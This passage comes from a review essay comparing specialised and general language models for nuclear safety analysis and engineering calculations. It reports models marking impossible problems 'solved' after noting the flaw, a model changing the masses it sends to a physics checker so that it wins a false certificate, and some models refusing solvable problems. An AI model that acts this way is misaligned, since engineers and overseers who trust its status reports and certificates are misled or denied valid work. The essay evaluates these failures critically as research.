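The drop after silencing all six neurons was statistically significant, and some answers lost important detail. For example, the fine-tuned model's answer about a station blackout included the steam-driven systems that keep water in the reactor. With the six neurons silenced, the answer included only the loss of power and the reactor shutdown. Lee concludes that the model's expertise depends on a group of neurons working together, and proposes that operators and regulators could monitor such groups to check the model's reasoning.

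The numbers support a much weaker conclusion. Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.123 and silencing the neurons lowered it by 0.011, so about 91% of the improvement remained. Most of what the model learned must therefore lie elsewhere, perhaps in the earlier layers, which Lee did not examine. Silencing one of the six neurons made no difference, and silencing another slightly improved the score. Lee nevertheless assigns the neurons specific roles, such as "procedural logic", based on individual answers.

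BLEU is also a poor measure of nuclear knowledge. "The operator must open the valve" and "the operator must close the valve" share most of their words, and Lee acknowledges that the score doesn't capture factual accuracy. BLEU penalises long answers too, because more of their words will be missing from the reference. Fine-tuning cut the average answer from 71 words to 23, so some of the improvement may come from the answers being shorter. To show that the six neurons have a special role, Lee would need to silence six others from the same layer and compare the number of factual errors.

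## Specialised nuclear document tools against general chatbots

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) included frontier models, which Hwang and colleagues left out of their test. In the study, done with the US National Reactor Innovation Center at Idaho National Laboratory, a specialised tool, ChatGPT and Claude each drafted the same section of a nuclear safety document. The specialised tool came last. However, it ran on GPT-4o, a general model from May 2024, rather than a narrow model, so the result mostly compares an old general model with two newer ones.

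### How the tool drafts a safety analysis

A documented safety analysis describes a nuclear facility, its hazards and possible accidents, and the equipment and management that protect against them. The US Department of Energy requires one before it authorises a facility. Sinha Roy and colleagues used the tool to write the first chapter of a preliminary analysis, which covers a facility as designed, for DOME, a test building for experimental reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. They assumed that DOME housed a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor.

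The tool is a pre-release Microsoft product for writing permit documents. Users upload design documents, and the software splits them into pieces of, for example, 1,200 tokens. A neural network called an embedding model turns each piece into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar lists. To write a section, the tool finds the pieces that best match the section's instructions and passes them to GPT-4o. One instance of GPT-4o coordinates the work, while others research, write and review. The tool can also query the laboratory's database of design records.

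The tool's specialisation therefore lies in its template, instructions and document library. A user could keep all three and replace GPT-4o with another model.

### Scores against two chatbots

Sinha Roy and colleagues gave all three systems the same prompt and compared their drafts of the section on the facility's major structures. ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and Claude on Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had released ten days before the report's date. A score of 5 meant that a draft had no significant deficiencies.

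| Criterion | Specialised tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The tool's worst error concerned the containment building, which has to keep radioactive material in. The design document limits the building's leak rate to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a set test pressure. Both chatbots gave this figure, but the tool gave 10,500, which appeared in none of the source documents. An engineer who relied on the draft might accept a building that leaked at almost twice the permitted rate.

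Claude's perfect scores also deserve some caution. Sinha Roy and colleagues praise its description of the reactor shutdown system, which uses "2-out-of-4" voting, meaning that any two of four channels can trigger a shutdown. The same passage lists only three channels, A, B and C. The design documents may explain the difference, but the report doesn't mention it. The report also doesn't state who assigned the scores or whether the scorers knew which system had written each draft, and the comparison covers only one section.

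The tool and the chatbots ran on different models, so the scores can't be used to separate the effect of the software from that of the model. A better test would run the tool on GPT-5.2, or give GPT-4o the same documents in an ordinary chat. Sinha Roy and colleagues name GPT-4o as the tool's main limitation and expect a fairer comparison after an upgrade to GPT-5.1. They also credit the tool with practical advantages, such as a larger document library and support for several authors at once. They list a larger token window as another advantage, but by their own figures GPT-4o can take in 128,000 tokens, compared with 400,000 for GPT-5.2 and 200,000 for Sonnet 4.6.

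### What the settings and the reviewers revealed

Sinha Roy and colleagues then varied five retrieval settings, one at a time, and had the tool rewrite the same section. With the source text split into 300-token pieces, the draft focused on the reactor building and neglected the other structures. Pieces of 600 tokens produced the most technical detail. At 2,400 tokens, the draft repeated its description of the reactor building almost word for word.

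The minimum match required between a piece and the instructions also seemed to affect the draft. With a minimum of 20%, the draft included common features of nuclear plants, such as a secondary control centre, that had no clear basis in the documents. With a minimum of 100%, it left out details such as the wind and snow loads. These patterns are plausible, but some of the differences could be due to chance, because GPT-4o can write a different text each time it receives the same prompt, and Sinha Roy and colleagues report repeated drafts for only one of the five settings.

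Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the whole chapter. It listed the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, thirty times the maximum DOME can host. It also described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other types of reactor. The analysts found the text wordy and repetitive, with few numbers and no tables. Some passages contained leftover instructions or fragments of conversation between the instances of GPT-4o.

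Replacing GPT-4o would not fix all of these problems. The embedding model could not process tables or images, so many design parameters never reached the language model. A length limit sometimes cut off the instances' discussions, leaving fragments in the chapter, and the feature that checks a whole document for consistency was not working. The project team had also written the prompts without the analysts' help. Other gaps arose because the hypothetical reactor's designers had not settled some values the analysts expected to see.

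Despite these complaints, the analysts estimated that starting from the draft would save about half the time needed to write the analysis by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues conclude that the tool produced an acceptable first draft and plan to use it on a second test facility. In places they describe the saving as "demonstrated", but they report no timed trial. The time saved also depends on how long it takes to find errors like the leak rate, which looked like a correct value.

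### Retrieval with an unchanged model

Ndum, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RADIANT-LLM*, also built a specialised system around a general model. It answers questions about nuclear safety, security and safeguards (measures against the diversion of material to weapons). The documents stay on the user's computers, and the system sends only the question and relevant excerpts to an outside model. Ndum and colleagues did not fine-tune that model. They scored the system's answers with five measures:

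- *Context precision* is the correctness of the answer, despite its name. Experts grade the meaning in steps of 0.25 from 0 to 1, and each number scores 1 minus its relative error. Most mixed answers give 60% of the weight to meaning and 40% to numbers.
- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support something in the answer.
- *Citation hit* records whether at least one citation points to the source that the experts used to write the question.
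- *Hallucination rate* is the share of claims that are wrong or that the available evidence doesn't support.
- *Visual recall* is the share of the required facts from a figure that appear in the answer.

The leak rate of 10,500 instead of 5,500 would score 1 − 5,000/5,500, or about 0.09, on the numerical part of context precision. If an answer gives several values for one quantity, the scorers use the closest, so an answer that included both figures would get full numerical credit, although the wrong one should raise its hallucination rate.

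Ndum and colleagues' detailed results don't support their claim that context precision and visual recall stayed between 85% and 98% as the library grew from one document to 250. Visual recall was 78% with five documents. In the first run with 100 documents, context precision fell to 59.9%, visual recall fell to 8.3% and the hallucination rate rose to 46.7%. In a second run with identical settings, they were 93.8%, 100% and 0% respectively.

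They attribute the bad run to the randomness of language models and do not think it undermines the system's robustness. For safety-critical work, though, this randomness is itself a reliability problem, because it is a failure of consistency, the first of the four components of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues identify. An engineer who asked the questions only once would not know whether the answers came from a good run or a bad one.

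The comparison with other systems used 12 questions about a single design report on a store for used nuclear fuel:

| System | Context precision | Citation precision | Citation hit | Hallucination rate | Visual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT-LLM (GPT-5, 250 documents) | 87.5% | 86.2% | 83.3% | 8.3% | 100% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2, web search) | 77.9% | 16.7% | 0% | 5.6% | 57.7% |
| University chatbot (GPT-5.2, no search) | 46.7% | 0% | 0% | 39.8% | 56.0% |
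| GPT-5.2 alone | 46.8% | 58.3% | 0% | 48.6% | 0% |

RADIANT-LLM had the design report in its library, and the other systems did not. Some questions asked which detection thresholds the report sets for doorway monitors, and a model without the report can only guess at those. ChatGPT could search the web and came within about ten percentage points of RADIANT-LLM on context precision, a gap of roughly one question out of 12. It also had a slightly lower hallucination rate. Ndum and colleagues conclude that nuclear work needs a dedicated, locally controlled retrieval system, but they did not test ChatGPT with the report uploaded, which would have shown whether the specialised software improves on having the right document. RADIANT-LLM's clearest advantage is citing the exact page, which helps an engineer check an answer.

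The gain can't have come from a narrow model, because RADIANT-LLM used GPT-5, a general model older than the GPT-5.2 behind its rivals. Another of the study's experiments shows more directly how much the documents matter. GPT-4o answered 15 questions about three textbook pages twice, first using its own descriptions of the figures and then using descriptions by GPT-5.2. Its context precision rose from 63.3% to 86.7%, and its hallucination rate fell from 48.3% to 10.0%.

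### What general models know about reactors

Without documents, a model has to rely on what it learned in training. Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026), in *NuclearQAv2*, tested this with 1,239 questions drawn from a nuclear engineering textbook. There were 750 yes-no questions, 206 that required a number and 283 that required a short verbal answer, such as the term for nuclei with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. The verbal questions test concepts but do not ask for a full explanation. These are the results for six of the nine models:

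| Model | Yes-no | Numerical | Verbal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 66.5% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9% | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 67.0% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.7% | 47.1% | 48.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 3.1% | 51.6% |

The three leading models score almost the same on yes-no questions but differ by up to 12.6 percentage points on numerical ones. gpt-oss-120B, which an operator can run on its own hardware, had the best numerical score. In the example numerical question that Yuchi and colleagues print, the model must give only a number, without reasoning. This may put some models at a disadvantage, and it leaves out the working that an engineer would want to see. Mistral 7B scored below chance on yes-no questions, so it probably often failed to follow the answer format.

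The benchmark accepts any number within 15% of the reference answer, which is generous for engineering but may compensate for vague questions. One question is how much natural uranium is needed to make enriched fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235, and the reference answer is 200 kg. The true figure depends on the fuel's enrichment and on how much uranium-235 stays in the waste, but the question includes neither. For fuel enriched to 4%, it is about 186 kg if the waste contains 0.2% uranium-235 and about 225 kg if it contains 0.3%. Both count as correct, but a careful engineer would first ask for the missing values.

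All nine models were general-purpose, so the benchmark can't show whether a narrow one would do better. One candidate for testing this is CurieLM, a version of Mistral that the engineering company Assystem fine-tuned for nuclear work. *CurieLM* (2024) reports a 13% improvement over the base models, but an improved Mistral model from 2024 may still be far behind gpt-oss-120B.

### Head-to-head tests in 2025 and 2026

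Developers built specialised medical models early on, yet *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) reported no conclusive evidence that they consistently beat general models in daily practice. More recently, in science and engineering, specialised models have outperformed general ones in some tests but not in others.

The strongest result for specialisation comes from semiconductor design. *A Generalizable Framework for Building Executable Domain-Specific LLMs under Data Scarcity* (2026) presents TCADGPT, a model fine-tuned for software that simulates how chips are made and behave. It answered 85.6% of 264 questions correctly. On general physics it scored 93.9%, only slightly ahead of GPT-4o's 90.9%. Its advantage was much larger on the simulation software's own commands, and in one category of simulation questions the best general model reached only 54.8%.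 Specialised training seems to help most with material that is rare in public text. However, the general models used for comparison included GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, which were already dated in 2026. Adding retrieval from a broad set of documents also cut TCADGPT's accuracy to 64.0%.

General models leave much less room for improvement on textbook engineering calculations. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark that generates problems from templates, Claude Sonnet 5 solved every structural analysis problem. Gemma 4 26B, a smaller relative of the model in the reactor operator study, solved 97.3%. The case for a model like Mini-Enedina rests partly on general models being poor at such calculations, so these results weaken it. Problems generated from templates are easier than an engineer's own questions, but Mini-Enedina's tests also used templates.

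Longer projects are still hard for general models. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest mean score, 54.6%, on the 26 extended engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench* (2026). Taking the best of eight attempts at each task raised the leading models' scores by 14 to 18 points, so their results vary considerably between attempts. A specialised system has plenty of room to improve on these scores, but they aren't evidence that narrowing the model would help.

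*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports an average score of 25.0% for four science-specialised models and 37.3% for 24 general ones. It cautions that the models also differed in size and training, so the gap does not measure the effect of specialisation alone.

### A fixed model among improving ones

A specialised model keeps the abilities of the general model it was built on, while newer general models improve. For example, *AstroMLab 4* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2025) claimed "benchmark-topping performance" for AstroSage 70B, an astronomy model. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, September 2026) tested it on 204 written-answer questions from astronomy competitions. AstroSage 70B scored 0.33 out of 1 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.71. De Haan and Ting also worked on the second paper, so hostility to specialised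 models is unlikely to explain the gap.

The second test used different questions, so AstroSage's lower ranking may not be due only to its age. Specialisation still helped, as AstroSage scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B, a general model of the same size, which scored 0.26. But GPT-OSS 20B, a newer general model with less than a third as many weights, scored 0.33, about the same as AstroSage, so waiting for a better general model would have brought roughly the same accuracy as specialising.

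The evidence for smaller astronomy models is weaker. Lama and colleagues report a gain of 0.08 for AstroSage 8B, but they compared it with a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had been, scored 0.12, higher than AstroSage's 0.10. *AstroMLab 3* (2024) reports that earlier specialised astronomy models failed to beat general models of similar size and that poor training methods had made many of them worse.

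Lama and colleagues caution that their comparison is not a definitive test of specialisation itself, because the astronomy models were not built on the strongest current general models. An operator could switch to a newer model but would have to repeat the training, because the weights that LoRA adds fit only the model they were trained for. A document library can stay in place when the model changes, which is one reason Ndum and colleagues preferred retrieval to fine-tuning.

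General models on outside servers also get retired. The government cloud service at Idaho National Laboratory allowed only GPT-4-series models, and GPT-4o was due to be retired there on 31 March 2026, about a month after the date of Sinha Roy and colleagues' report. They therefore evaluated a configuration that was about to be withdrawn, and the best retrieval settings may be different for its successor. A model on an operator's own computers changes only when the operator changes it, so its test results remain valid for longer. That stability can justify some loss of accuracy in an industry that has to document what it tested.

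### What specialisation costs

*CurieLM* describes access to good nuclear data as the first hurdle in fine-tuning a nuclear model. De Costa (2025), in *Practical Application of Large Language Models in the Nuclear Power Generation Industry*, adds that Canadian reactor sites use their own jargon and ambiguous acronyms, which are rare in public text. De Costa concludes that careful prompts and a glossary can postpone the expense of training a model on site documents, although TCADGPT's results on software commands suggest that this vocabulary may be a strong reason to train one.

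Specialised systems also need experts to evaluate them. Ndum and colleagues tried to score citations automatically, but wrong references to nearby pages looked so similar to correct ones that no threshold could separate them without a lot of expert checking, so they went back to judging citations by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues also found expert review labour-intensive, and call for a standard measure of quality for nuclear documents. An operator has to repeat at least part of this evaluation after retraining or replacing a tool's model.

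Fine-tuning can also damage skills that users would expect the model to keep. In *Blueprint2CAD* (2026), Qwen3-VL 8B, a general model that accepts images, was fine-tuned on one engineering-drawing task and tested on another. Its accuracy fell from about 32% to 24%, no better than guessing among four options. But in 54% of cases it chose the letter just after the correct one, apparently because it treated the drawing itself as the first option. The model may have become better at matching drawings but worse at reporting the match. *ToolWeaver* (2026) reports a larger and more general loss. One way of training a model to use software tools cut its average score on general tests from 66.8% to 43.9%, while another method lowered it by 8.4 points.

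These losses matter for a document like a safety analysis. The chapter on DOME had to combine information about a building's loads and ventilation and the reactor's cooling system with industry guidance on what the text should contain. A model narrowed to reactor physics could help with part of one section, but an engineer would still need a general model, or several other narrow ones, to draft the rest.

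## General models checked by physics software, and problems with no solution

A general model may not need narrowing if separate software checks its work. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) describes such a system, called PHACT. A language model proposes a design, and an engine, a small solver for the relevant field, decides whether to certify it. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older general model from Google, with no extra training. It gave valid designs for 26 of 50 feasible goals in five unrelated fields on its own, and for 44 with the engine.

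This supports the view that reliability can come from the checker instead of a narrow model. But physics software checks only what its equations cover, and it helps only if the model can't override its result. Two studies from October 2026 found that general models can accurately calculate a mechanical limit, state that a design exceeds it, and still report the problem as solved.

### From proposal to verdict

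PHACT leaves the model's weights alone and uses the engine each time somebody asks for a design, whereas BeamPERL used a solver only to reward answers during training. A request goes through these steps:

1. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, such as an electronic filter with a certain cutoff frequency.
2. The model proposes a complete design and sends its values to the engine.
3. The engine calculates the relevant quantities from published equations. If the design meets every requirement, the engine certifies it and the loop ends.
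4. If the design fails, the engine returns the law it violates, the required value and the value the design produced. The model revises the design and tries again.
5. The loop can also end with "impossible", when several different designs fail for the same physical reason, or with "unknown", when the goal is outside what the engine can calculate.

Successful runs needed a median of one or two calls to the engine. More detailed feedback helped only when requirements interacted. For DNA strands that had to meet two linked requirements, feedback that identified which input to change cut the average number of attempts from 2.5 to 1.7. This feedback made no difference for filters, because the model could work out the correction itself.

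### Results with and without the engine

Vyas and Stoev wrote ten feasible and five impossible goals in each field. These are the results for the feasible ones with the engine:

| Field | Certified | No verdict | Wrongly called impossible | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone rotors | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| DNA strands | 8 of 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs of black holes | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Electronic filters | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
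| Drug-carrying particles | 9 of 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All fields | 44 of 50 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The success rate rose from 52% (95% confidence interval 39–65%) to 88% (76–94%). In the three runs with no verdict, the model read the engine's rejection and stopped without submitting another design. Some of the gain may come from having more than one attempt, since the model on its own had only one.

The model was first given the 25 impossible goals without the engine and with no option to decline. In seven cases it produced a design that the engine later accepted, although no valid design existed. When the prompt allowed it to answer "impossible", this happened only twice, but the model also refused four feasible goals. When it worked with the safest version of the engine, it received no false certificates. However, a stalled run also produces no false certificate, and Vyas and Stoev do not report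 how many runs ended in a clear "impossible" verdict, so this result does not show that the model recognised all 25 goals as impossible.

The loop also depends on how well the model uses the engine. Without the engine, Llama 3.3 70B, a general model from Meta, matched Gemini at 52%, but with it Llama reached only 66%. After a correction, it often wrote the right value in its reply without submitting it for checking. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached no verdict on any of the 25 impossible goals. A narrow model would also need to be good at revising and resubmitting designs, and training on one field alone might not teach it that.

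### A correct check of the wrong system

An engine can certify a design for an impossible goal when the model changes the question. One of the goals concerned two black holes of 36 and 29 solar masses and asked the model to verify that their chirp mass was 50. The chirp mass is a combination of the two masses that governs how quickly they spiral together:

M = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

The chirp mass of this pair is 28.1 solar masses, so the claim is false. But if the engine takes both the masses and the claimed chirp mass from the model, the model could submit two black holes of 57.4 solar masses each, whose chirp mass is 50. The engine would then correctly confirm the calculation, but for a different pair.

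Vyas and Stoev ran three goals of this kind five times each. When the model chose the most probable token at every step, it obtained a false certificate in 10 of the 15 runs.

Vyas and Stoev solve this by taking the fixed values directly from the goal, so that the model can't change them, and having the engine calculate the result itself. This version issued no false certificates in 80 runs with impossible goals. They argue that its design makes false certificates impossible, which is right within its equations, provided that the software has the correct fixed values. In their tests, they wrote the goals themselves. When users make requests in their own words, something has to identify the fixed values and copy them correctly. If a language model does that, it can still get a fixed value wrong before the engine starts.

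### What a certificate covers

A certificate shows that a design satisfies the engine's equations for the values it received. As an invented example, suppose a user wants a filter with a cutoff of 1 kHz and has a capacitor of 100 nF. The formula R = 1/(2πfC) gives a resistor of about 1,592 ohms, and an engine that checks the cutoff frequency would certify it. The filter could still be wrong for four reasons:

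- *Wrong equations.* The formula ignores whatever the filter is connected to. A device with a resistance of 1,592 ohms across the capacitor would raise the cutoff to 2 kHz.
- *Wrong inputs.* If the capacitor's real value is 80 nF, the cutoff is 1.25 kHz.
- *Missing constraints.* The resistor may overheat, but the engine won't check this unless somebody has included a limit on its power.
- *A misread request.* The same formula applies to filters that pass low frequencies and filters that pass high ones, so checking the cutoff can't reveal that the model designed the wrong type.

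Vyas and Stoev note, for instance, that a drug formulation can satisfy their theory of how particles clump together and still fail in the laboratory because of forces the theory leaves out. Their statement that every certificate is true therefore means only that each is true according to the engine's physics. The same engine issues the certificates and scores the designs, so the test can't expose an error in that physics.

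The loop's "impossible" verdict does not prove that a problem has no solution, because it rests on a few failed designs and another might work. The loop wrongly labelled one feasible drug formulation impossible.

For simple problems, the engine doesn't need a language model. A short program that rearranged the formulas solved all seven filter problems and all seven chirp-mass problems that Vyas and Stoev tried. They conclude that the model contributes by interpreting ordinary language and working across fields without a separate program for each. That is close to the best argument for Mini-Enedina, except that PHACT's model handles five fields instead of one.

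PHACT still relies on specialisation, but in the engine instead of the model, because each field needs its own equations, which someone has to write and validate. The study doesn't show whether a narrow model would have done better or worse in the same loop. An independent test with goals set by other people would be useful, because both authors work for the company that funded the study and offers a product based on PHACT.

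### Impossible problems without a checker

Many general models now solve engineering problems accurately without a solver. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, tested whether such models also reject problems that have no solution. They gave 14 general models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a solvable version and an impossible one that differed in a single value or assumption. In one impossible version, a beam carried more load than it could support. In another, a shallow strip was supposed to snap to the opposite curve but was too flat to do so.

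Two independent solvers confirmed every answer and every impossibility. The models worked without tools and had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Nothing in the prompt warned them that a problem might be impossible. A separate set of 25 solvable problems measured calculation. These are the first-run results for eight of the models:

| Model | Solvable problems solved | Impossible problems rejected |
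|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 of 25 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 5 | 25 of 25 | 23 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 of 25 | 28 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 of 25 | 7 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 of 25 | 28 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 of 25 | 3 of 30 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 25 | 2 of 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 25 | 10 of 30 |

Models that calculate well tend to reject more impossible problems, with large exceptions. GPT-5.5 solved fewer problems than Opus 4.8 but rejected four times as many impossible ones. gpt-oss-120b rejected ten impossible problems, but this is not evidence of good judgement because it also rejected 14 of the 30 solvable versions, each time saying that the calculation was difficult to do by hand.

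Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 impossible problems between them. All 12 replies pointed out the flaw, but 11 then answered a corrected version of the problem and reported "solved". In one problem, a beam rested on ground that could push it up but not hold it down. A gauge reading showed the left end moving down by 2.84 mm, but the other data implied that it lifted by 3.49 mm. Fable 5.1 noted the contradiction, ignored the gauge and gave the solution for a lifted end.

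Ignoring a suspect gauge can be sensible, and an engineer who read the reply would know what had happened, but a program that read only the status would not detect it. In 5 of the 11 replies, the correction appeared in the prose but not in the structured answer. Yang and Wang used other language models to classify these replies and compared the numbers with the solvers' results, but no engineer checked the classification.

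The rejection rate also changed between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three early runs, but only 12 in a run with the same prompts that started about a day later. Its accuracy on the solvable versions barely changed, with 28 of 30 correct. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or its answers varied that much between runs. Either would be a problem for an operator who had approved the model after one test.

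### A disk above its burst speed

*Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) distinguishes a model's ability to calculate a limit from its decision to reject a design that exceeds it. The study used only beams and turbine disks, and set each load or speed at a known percentage above or below the limit.

One problem describes a steel disk with a hole in the middle and blades around its rim. Before it enters service, a test is supposed to spin it at 21,090 revolutions per minute (rpm). The spin pulls the disk apart, and the steel has to hold it together. Steel in this problem can carry a stress of 1,000 MPa and no more, so the disk bursts once all of it has reached that stress. The angular speed ω at which this happens follows from

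ω² = Y(1 − a/b) / [ρ(b² − a³/b)/3 + σ/ω₀²]

where Y is the greatest stress the steel can carry, a and b are the radii of the hole and the rim (99 and 170 mm), and ρ is the density (7,850 kg/m³). The blades pull on the rim with a stress σ of 87.2 MPa at the operating speed ω₀, which is 17,270 rpm, and their pull grows with the square of the speed.

The burst speed is 20,881 rpm, and the test speed is 1% above it. Because the forces grow with the square of the speed, holding the disk together at the test speed would require an average stress of about 1,020 MPa, more than the steel can carry.

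The problem asks five questions. Only the first, the speed at which the steel begins to yield, has a valid answer. The others concern the disk during or after the test, such as how much the hole has widened, but the disk would burst before it could be measured. The correct response is therefore "cannot solve", with the burst speed as the reason.

Six models, including GPT-6-Astra and Opus 5.5, rejected this disk and the other nine that were up to 1% over the limit. Opus 4.8 rejected none of the ten and reported numbers for each with the status "solved".

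Yang and Wang print part of such a reply from Opus 5, about another disk whose test speed was 0.29% over its limit. The reply includes the calculated burst speed and a statement that the test speed is higher, but it then gives the yielded zone as extending to the rim and the status as "solved". The yielded zone reaches the rim exactly at the burst speed, so this answer describes a slower test than the one in the question. Software that relied on the status would continue as if the disk were intact, although it would have burst before reaching the test speed.

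Rounding matters when the excess is this small. If the first disk's steel could actually carry 1,025 MPa and the figure was rounded to 1,000, the disk would survive, though no engineer should approve a test with so little margin. Rounding probably doesn't excuse accepting the eight disks that were 3% or more above the limit, since they stayed impossible in every combination of rounded values that Yang and Wang checked. Opus 5 still accepted four of them and Opus 4.8 accepted three.

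### Calculating a limit and acting on it

The main test contained 20 impossible beams, 18 impossible disks and equal numbers of solvable ones. These are the results for eight of the 12 models:

| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | Solvable problems solved | Solvable problems rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 38 of 38 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 38 of 38 | 0 |
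| GPT-6-Astra | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 37 of 38 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 38 of 38 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 of 20 | 10 of 18 | 6 of 38 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 38 of 38 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 38 of 38 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 18 | 36 of 38 | 0 |

Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected almost none of the impossible beams, and the ones they missed included some loaded 10% or 30% beyond collapse. Five of Gemini's failures were calls that produced no answer. When asked separately for the limits of some of the beams and disks, these models had median errors of at most 0.014%, so poor calculation doesn't explain the failures.

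Ambiguous wording partly explains why the models accepted impossible beams. The beams change thickness at the middle support, and standard theory uses the weaker section there, but the problems did not state this rule. Using the stronger section makes 14 of the 20 impossible beams solvable. Of the six that are impossible with either section, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected one and Opus 4.8 rejected none. When Yang and Wang added the rule to the problem text and said the data were exact, Opus 5 still rejected only 5 of the 20 beams. For 13 of the 15 it accepted, its reply stated that the load was impossible.

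The models did far better when asked only whether a design was possible. Yang and Wang wrote 80 new problems and asked whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and accepted all 40 solvable ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which received only the beams, also made no mistakes. But when Yang and Wang asked Opus 5 for full answers on the same impossible designs, and told it to decline if any answer had no valid value, it accepted 21 of the 40.

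The separate question therefore looks like a useful check before a model does the full calculation. It doesn't show what went wrong in the full answers, because a model may calculate a limit only when asked about it. Yang and Wang also recommend testing the question on solvable designs and on designs that the full answers accept before relying on it.

Access to Python did not detectably increase the number of impossible problems that either Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 rejected. With Python, Opus 5 accepted 28 of them, and in 22 of those cases its own program had printed a limit below the stated load or speed. PHACT avoids this failure because only the engine can issue a certificate. For the disk, a few lines of ordinary code could compare 21,090 with 20,881 and stop the process, whatever the model wrote.

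When the prompt gave the certified limit and said whether the load or speed was above or below it, the three models in this experiment rejected 159 of 160 impossible cases. They may have just followed the word "above", so this doesn't show that they understood the mechanics any better. Even with this information, GPT-6-Luna still rejected many solvable disk problems.

### The cost in solvable problems

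A rejection rate means little without the number of solvable problems the model also rejects. In the main test, 11 of the 12 models rejected none of the 38 solvable problems. GPT-6-Luna rejected 18, so its 19 correct rejections on the beams are much less impressive.

Efforts to make models more cautious had mixed results. One prompt offered one point for a correct answer, deducted nine for a wrong one and gave zero for declining. It raised Opus 4.8's rejections of impossible disk problems from 5 to 18 out of 18 and Opus 5's from 9 to 18, and neither model rejected a solvable one. But with the same prompt, Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 solvable beam problems.

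Yang and Wang's first study found a different drawback. When the models could label a problem "flawed" and explain why, Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9, but its correct answers to the solvable versions fell from 24 to 19. It wrongly rejected only two solvable problems, so most of the loss came from problems it accepted but failed to solve. Sonnet 5.5 had less room to improve because it already rejected 27 impossible problems, and its correct answers to the solvable ones fell from 29 to 25. Opus 5 rejected more impossible problems and solved more of the solvable ones.

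Whether such losses are acceptable depends on how often impossible requests occur. They made up half of the problems in these tests, but suppose they make up 1% of an office's 10,000 requests. If a change raises Opus 4.8's rejections of impossible requests from 9 to 30 out of 30, it would catch 70 more of them. If the same change lowers its correct answers to solvable requests from 24 to 19 out of 30, it would answer about 1,650 fewer of those correctly. The office might still prefer the change if another check catches wrong answers and nothing else catches impossible requests.

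### How well general models now calculate

Results on two sets of mechanics problems do not support the claim that general models are poor at engineering calculations. In Yang and Wang's first study, 11 of 13 models solved at least 45 of 52 standard problems, and four solved all 52. The 25 harder problems combined effects that textbook methods treat separately, such as elastic bending and permanent deformation. Seven of 14 models solved at least 22 of them. The models used no solver or other tool, and most answers had to be within about 1% of the correct value.

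Mini-Enedina's published metrics do not show that it can match this on much simpler shafts. Among the general models, GPT-6-Astra was also consistently accurate, solving all 25 harder problems in each of three runs, but GPT-6-Sol solved only 16 of them every time.

Smaller and openly available models did worse. Haiku 4.5 solved 13 of the 52 standard problems and gpt-oss-120b solved 11, and neither solved any of the harder ones. This is a concern for operators who need to run a model on their own computers, especially as gpt-oss-120b had the best numerical score on the nuclear textbook questions. A small narrow model might still calculate better than the general models these operators can run, though it wouldn't have that advantage over a leading commercial model.

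The problems were also tidier than real engineering work, because they came from templates, gave all the necessary data in text and required no reading of drawings. The models were slower than conventional software, which can evaluate the burst-speed formula almost instantly. In the second study, their median reply times ranged from 77 seconds for GPT-6-Luna to more than 11 minutes for Opus 4.8.

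### Whether narrow models would reject impossible problems

Neither of Yang and Wang's studies included a narrow model, so they can't show whether specialisation helps a model recognise an impossible problem. The published tests of Mini-Enedina, BeamPERL and the reactor examination model can't show this either, because every question in them had an answer.

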